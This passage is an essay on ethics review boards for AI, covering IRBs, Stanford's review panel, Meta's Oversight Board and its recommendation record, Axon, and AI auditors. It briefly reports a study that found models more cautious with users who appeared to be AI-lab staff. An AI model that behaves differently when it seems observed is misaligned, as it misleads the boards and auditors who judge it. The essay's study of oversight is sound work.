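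A trial could test whether recruiters notice plain discrimination, wrong facts and relevant circumstances that the system ignored, though it couldn't settle how much a gap in employment should count. A law could require reviewers to pass that test before an employer relies on them, and still give Ben a right to have someone reconsider how she weighed his two years away from work.

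## What can an ethics review board add?

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies how much a two-year gap in employment should count. At the company Ben applied to, the recruiter decides this in about 30 seconds per résumé, and a colleague with a different list may decide differently. An ethics review board, a standing group that examines systems, policies or cases on ethical grounds and then advises or decides, could settle the question once for every applicant. It might rule that time spent caring for a relative doesn't count against anyone and that the ranking software must ignore it.

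A board that writes the rule before the vacancy opens doesn't know which applicants will gain from it, so its members can't write it to favour someone they like. The board can include people the rule affects, such as carers, alongside managers and engineers. It can also refuse to let the company use the tool at all, whereas the recruiter can only overrule one ranking at a time. A written rule will still miss cases nobody foresaw, as Hart's rule against vehicles in the park did, so the company would need the recruiter to apply it and report where it works badly.

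Board members can also argue with one another, though there is little evidence that this helps. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion after an AI debate didn't make people more accurate, but those questions had right answers. In an argument about fairness, one member may raise a consideration the others missed, which separate votes would not reveal. The board should still collect each person's view in writing before it meets, in case a forceful member pressures the others into agreeing.

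### Committees that approve research

The oldest model comes from medicine. Research-ethics committees have had the power to review studies before they start, and to reject them, since the 1960s, according to *Looking before we leap* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2023), a summary of a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and two partners. Americans call these committees institutional review boards (IRBs). Their principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979 and are respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. The report was a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A federal policy called the Common Rule turns the principles into requirements, and researchers can't start collecting data until the IRB approves their plan.

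Most AI research never reaches an IRB. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that the Common Rule covers research about people, and many IRBs decide that a study of an algorithm isn't about people. Under the rules, IRBs must also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A university team could therefore build a model that ranks job applicants without asking anyone's approval, even though the people it later ranked would bear the consequences.

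Kherroubi Garcia reports further weaknesses. Many committees lack the money and expertise to assess AI projects. Their principles assume that researchers deal directly with the people they study, as in a drug trial, and the committees struggle with harms that emerge late in a project. Committees inside companies disclose too little about how they make decisions. The report recommends reviewing high-risk projects more than once, for example when a team collects its data and again when it publishes. It also recommends paying committee members, whose work has traditionally been unpaid.

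### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein and colleagues designed a board at Stanford University to cover the harms to society that IRBs leave out. To make researchers take part, an AI institute at the university agreed not to release grant money until a team had completed the review, although the institute kept the final decision on each grant.

Each team submits a short statement about the risks its project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In early rounds, researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The board now also asks which principles the team will follow to reduce the risk, and how the project's design applies them. At least two panel members from different fields read each statement, comment in writing and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the projects that worry its members most,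 so everyone has recorded a view before the discussion. The first comments go out anonymously, because panel members and applicants are often colleagues.

One team of six faculty members wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and which pupils would be represented in the data. It also noticed that the team planned to have the software learn to keep pupils engaged for as long as possible. Such a tutor could do best by concentrating on pupils who were likely to stay anyway, at the expense of those at risk of dropping out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room, to test them with diverse groups, and to work with experts in educational equity throughout. Someone reviewing a single tutoring session could not have raised the point about dropouts, because it concerned the software's goal.

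In its first year, the board reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked all six large teams and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal. The most common concerns were harm to minority groups, a lack of outside participation in the research, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. All of them were willing to go through it again.

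These results are encouraging but don't establish how much difference the review made. If it influenced none of the teams that didn't reply, the share of small projects it influenced falls to just under 40%. Bernstein and colleagues say they don't know how researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied for the grant because of the review. The people who designed the board also evaluated it, though they had outsiders conduct the interviews.

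The perfect approval record is also hard to interpret, much like a recruiter's approval of 97 of an agent's 100 requests. Perhaps the threat of losing the money made every team fix its project, or perhaps the board was too easily satisfied, as one case suggests. A team developing a way to sense stress at work acknowledged that oppressive employers could use it for surveillance. The panel asked for specific design features to reduce the risk. The board accepted the team's description of how it would protect its data and its promise to explain the privacy features in every paper it published. The promise might influence other engineers, but an employer who wanted to monitor staff could ignore it.

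A company could use its purchasing budget in the same way. If Ben's prospective employer refused to pay for the ranking tool until its board had finished reviewing it, the supplier would have a reason to answer questions that it might ignore after the sale.

### Google's council and Axon's board

Companies that develop AI have set up their own boards, with mixed results. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it.

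The failure of Google's council shows how hard it is to choose a board's members. It is weak evidence about what such a board can do, because the council never advised on anything. James's defenders could say that a board without conservatives would not represent the American public. Her critics could reply that a company shouldn't seek advice on fairness from someone who opposes protections for the people its products affect. Google had announced the members without first agreeing with its staff on how to choose them.

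In 2019 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice not to put facial recognition on the cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project.

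The vote hadn't stopped the company, but the resignations did, at least for a time. Public resignation gives even an advisory board real power, but members can use it only once, and the company then loses their advice.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up the most powerful of these boards. Its Oversight Board, made up of experts from around the world, began work in 2020 and hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta must follow the board's ruling on a particular post. It must also respond publicly to the board's broader recommendations within 60 days, but it can reject them.

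Many of the Oversight Board's cases depend on value judgements. In its 2026 decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board considered a deepfake of a local politician that Meta had left on Facebook. It ruled that the video contained hate speech against refugees and that Meta should remove it.

Meta's Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Social Media Today reports that in 2023 the board overturned Meta's original decision in around 90% of its cases. The board picks the cases it hears, so this isn't Meta's overall error rate, but it does suggest that the other appeals include many uncorrected mistakes. The Cato Institute's *New Report Analyzing Meta's Oversight Board Finds Mixed Impact Advancing Free Expression* credits the board with fixing errors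 in dozens of cases, mostly by restoring speech, but calls this a tiny fraction of the errors people referred to it.

The recommendations reach far more people than the rulings do. The board tracks what Meta did with each recommendation, and the table shows its count as of August 2025.

| What Meta did | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it out, as published information shows | 60 | 19% |
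| Carried out part of it, as published information shows | 47 | 15% |
| Reported progress | 89 | 28% |
| Said it had done it or did it already, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Declined it | 46 | 15% |
| Left it out of its response or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The board's supporters often say that Meta has adopted about three quarters of its advice. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) say Meta adopted roughly 75% "either whole or in part". The first four rows add up to about that, but they include promises still in progress and claims without published evidence. Published information shows that Meta carried out 34% in whole or in part. Similarly, Meta's own appendix for the second half of 2025 lists 21 of 89 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and two as having no further updates.

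Some of the changes were still large. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other. The board advised Meta to stop treating every such use as praise, and Meta largely agreed. After the change, the board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. The team only compared posts from before and after the change, and news from the Middle East also affects how often people use the word, so the new rule may not explain all of the increase.

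Another recommendation concerned a human mistake that software had repeated. A reviewer at Meta had wrongly marked a Colombian cartoon about police violence as breaking the rules and added it to a bank of banned images. Software then removed the cartoon wherever anyone posted it, so a moderator who restored one copy would not have stopped the removal of others. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes how the board urged Meta to check the bank for images whose removal people often appealed successfully. Meta has since set up a team to manage the bank and a system to detect such errors.

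The board also asked Meta to let people explain the context of a post when they appeal. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules, and 80% of those people added an explanation. Ben would benefit from the same option.

In Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, calls it "a little bit of a fiction" that the individual rulings mean very much by themselves. According to the same article, Meta can rewrite its policies against the board's advice, often without much explanation. The board also doesn't always use the influence it has. In 2021, when Meta asked whether it should ban Donald Trump permanently, the board passed the decision back to Meta.

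In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) finds that the board achieved meaningful independence, shed light on Meta's opaque processes and secured meaningful reforms. But as her title suggests, she doubts that it made Meta's power over speech legitimate. Similarly, a good board at an employer could improve the rule about employment gaps without giving the company any more right to impose it on applicants who had no say.

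### What the current proposals would let a board decide

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up something like the Oversight Board, on three conditions. The members must be independent, meaning the company can't withdraw their funding, control who joins or punish them for their decisions. The board must judge by standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as international human rights law or a charter the company has committed itself to. It must publish its decisions and reasons, along with the company's responses. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and come from many parts of the world. The board would issue binding rulings on specific decisions and advice on wider policy.

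They compare this with Anthropic's existing arrangements. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints a majority of the company's directors, which they call innovative. But the trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it in ways that few people understand. They also cite Suzanne Nossel, a fellow member of the Oversight Board, who objects that the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise users' rights. Her September 2026 article in Just Security, *Tying Tech to the Mast*, takes its title from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A company that gives a board binding power similarly limits its own choices before it is tempted.

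Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in the success of the oversight model they helped to run, and the comparison with social media doesn't always hold. Meta can carry out a ruling on a post by removing it. If a board ruled that a chatbot had been wrong to refuse a question about a religious group, the conversation would already be over, and the company would have to change how the chatbot answers similar questions. That would probably mean further training, which could also alter its answers to other questions. The board would then need to see tests of the retrained chatbot to know whether the company had complied. Binding rulings would work better on things a company can change directly, such as its written principles, its instructions to raters or a decision to sell the chatbot to employers.

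Another article in Just Security argues that any single body is unlikely to be enough and calls for several, including oversight boards, civil-society groups, academic labs and "user councils". Each could question a company's decisions from a different position. Under this proposal, none of them would answer to governments or companies, which leaves open who would pay for them and who could make a company listen.

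European advisers have focused on what public bodies can do. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a joint statement with the Commission's chief scientific advisers in November 2026. The statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), calls for Europe to build its own capacity to evaluate AI systems, independently of the companies that develop them. Under its proposals, low-risk uses could go ahead faster, while risky, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses would need stronger testing and human oversight. A board that could rely on public evaluators would not have to take a company's word for how its system behaves. The European Group is a kind of ethics board that can recommend standards to lawmakers but can't block a product.

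### Boards that judge values and auditors who test safety

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, concerns a different kind of check. According to the National Law Review, it has four layers. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly for cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team tests whether those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them. A committee of independent directors receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

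All of this is voluntary, and the accord sets no penalties. It doesn't specify who counts as independent, who chooses the auditor, what the auditor must test, whether the public will see the results, or what the committee must do if the auditor finds a serious fault. It does suggest that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

An ethics board can question what a company wants its model to do, whereas an auditor of this kind checks whether the model does it. If a company decided that its chatbot should refuse every question about abortion, the chatbot could pass an audit by refusing them all. Whether the chatbot should answer those questions is a value judgement, as is whether a hiring tool should mark applicants down for employment gaps. The accord's committee of directors could take up such questions, but its job under the accord is to oversee audits, and directors also have to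 consider the company's profits.

A board would still need auditors to tell it how a system behaves, and auditing has its own problems. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of the most advanced models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, but Chiodo warns that auditors who work alongside staff and socialise with them will find it hard to criticise them.

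Models may also behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI labs. A board that judged a chatbot from the company's own demonstration might therefore see slightly more cautious behavior than the public does.

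### Money, access and the power to refuse

The most common objection to company boards is that whoever pays for them controls them. Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and can't take the money back. That has allowed the board to criticise Meta sharply, for example in April 2025 over its "hasty" dismantling of fact-checking in the United States. But a trust doesn't oblige a company to keep paying. According to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, Meta promised in 2024 to give at least $30 million a year for three years, then added only $13 million in May 2026 to keep the board running through 2028. Platformer reported that Meta had considered ending its support altogether, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. Members who know this may choose their criticisms more carefully, though it would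 be hard to tell whether they do.

The same conflict arises when developers choose their own safety auditors. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that governments instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risks. This could work for harms that lead to claims, such as a cyberattack. It would do less for value judgements, because an insurer would lose little if a tool treated carers unfairly but lawfully.

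Public money alone isn't enough either. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, reports that vacancies have often stopped work at the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism programmes. Only the chair serves full-time, and at the end of 2023 the board had 25 staff, one of whom was identified as a technologist. It had published eight reports and four follow-up assessments since its creation.

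Boards are also slow. Platformer notes that the Oversight Board can take most of a year to reach a decision, and an AI company may have replaced its model by then. The delay matters less when a board is setting a rule that will last for years than when a person is waiting to hear about a job. Individual complaints need a body that can handle large numbers of them. One example is Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes with social media platforms under EU law. According to its *Transparency Report* (2025), it received nearly 10,000 disputes and issued over 1,500 decisions between November 2024 and August 2025.

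A reviewer depends heavily on the company whose decisions it checks. Appeals Centre Europe complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms can't or won't provide the content it needs to check their decisions. The Oversight Board likewise says it never gets as much access as it would like. A hiring board would face the same difficulty with a supplier that kept its model secret, unless the employer made access a condition of the purchase.

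Even a board with a varied membership may see an unrepresentative set of cases. In 2024, 58% of the cases people submitted to the Oversight Board came from Europe, the United States and Canada, and 3% came from sub-Saharan Africa. Some of the gap must reflect how many people use Meta's platforms in each region, but people who don't know that the board exists won't appeal to it, however well its members understand their countries. Stanford's panel drew on nine departments, from anthropology to medicine, but had no members from the communities that the research might affect, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation. Ben's employer could put a carer on its board, though one carer can't speak for everyone with a gap on their résumé.

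The last objection is that most boards can't stop a product. In TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?*, Zahra Timsah, who runs a company that sells AI governance software, calls a committee that can't influence or stop a deployment "ethics theater". Some committees do have that power. BlackLine, a software company, lets its committee halt projects, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay the release of a model. But OpenAI's committee doesn't publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often it has objected. Just Security notes that the committee's existence didn't prevent OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution, including from former employees. The committee may have considered the features and found them acceptable, but without published reasons outsiders can't judge whether it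 was right.

Timsah's phrase is too harsh on boards that only advise, since Axon took its board's advice on facial recognition and Meta changed its rule on "shaheed". Advice seems to work when following it costs the company little. The power to refuse a launch is most useful when the launch is worth a lot of money, which is also when a company is least willing to grant that power.

### Language models on ethics committees

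Ethics committees are often overworked. Some institutional review board (IRB) offices in the United States have a single employee, and slow approvals can delay useful research or push scientists to rush it. *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes a proposal by Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Joel Seah, Brian Earp and colleagues to build language models specifically for IRBs. A model could flag missing information and obvious errors, leaving members more time for the harder ethical questions. It might also make committees more consistent.

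Seah worries that IRB members would defer to the model. He argues that a doctor has the medical training to question a diagnostic tool, but IRB members are usually clinicians, scientists, lawyers, religious leaders or lay people, and many IRBs include no ethicist who could question a model's moral advice. The worry is sound, but Seah overestimates how well training protects doctors. In experiments on automation bias, experienced radiologists and physicians also followed wrong advice from a machine, in a field where they could check the answer. Adding an ethicist would probably help a committee less than Seah's argument implies.

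How a committee used the model would matter more. Members could write down their own concerns first and then read the model's list to see what they had missed. Models' ability to weigh considerations is largely untested, so the committee could ask only for the list, not for a recommendation to approve or reject. Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, who directs regulatory affairs at a medical research institute in New York, would similarly use AI to sort applications, check that they are complete and confirm that reviewers have considered the relevant rules, but he thinks it is unreliable for a full ethical review.

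Committees already face a simpler form of deference. Thomas Harter, who chairs an IRB, says researchers sometimes leave the ethics to the committee, while the committee relies on the researchers to get the science right. AI could make this harder to notice, because some researchers now use it to write their study plans. If a committee checked such a plan with a similar model, that model might fail to flag a risk that the first one had left out. The committee would at least need a model from a different developer, and a member who had read the plan before seeing the model's assessment.
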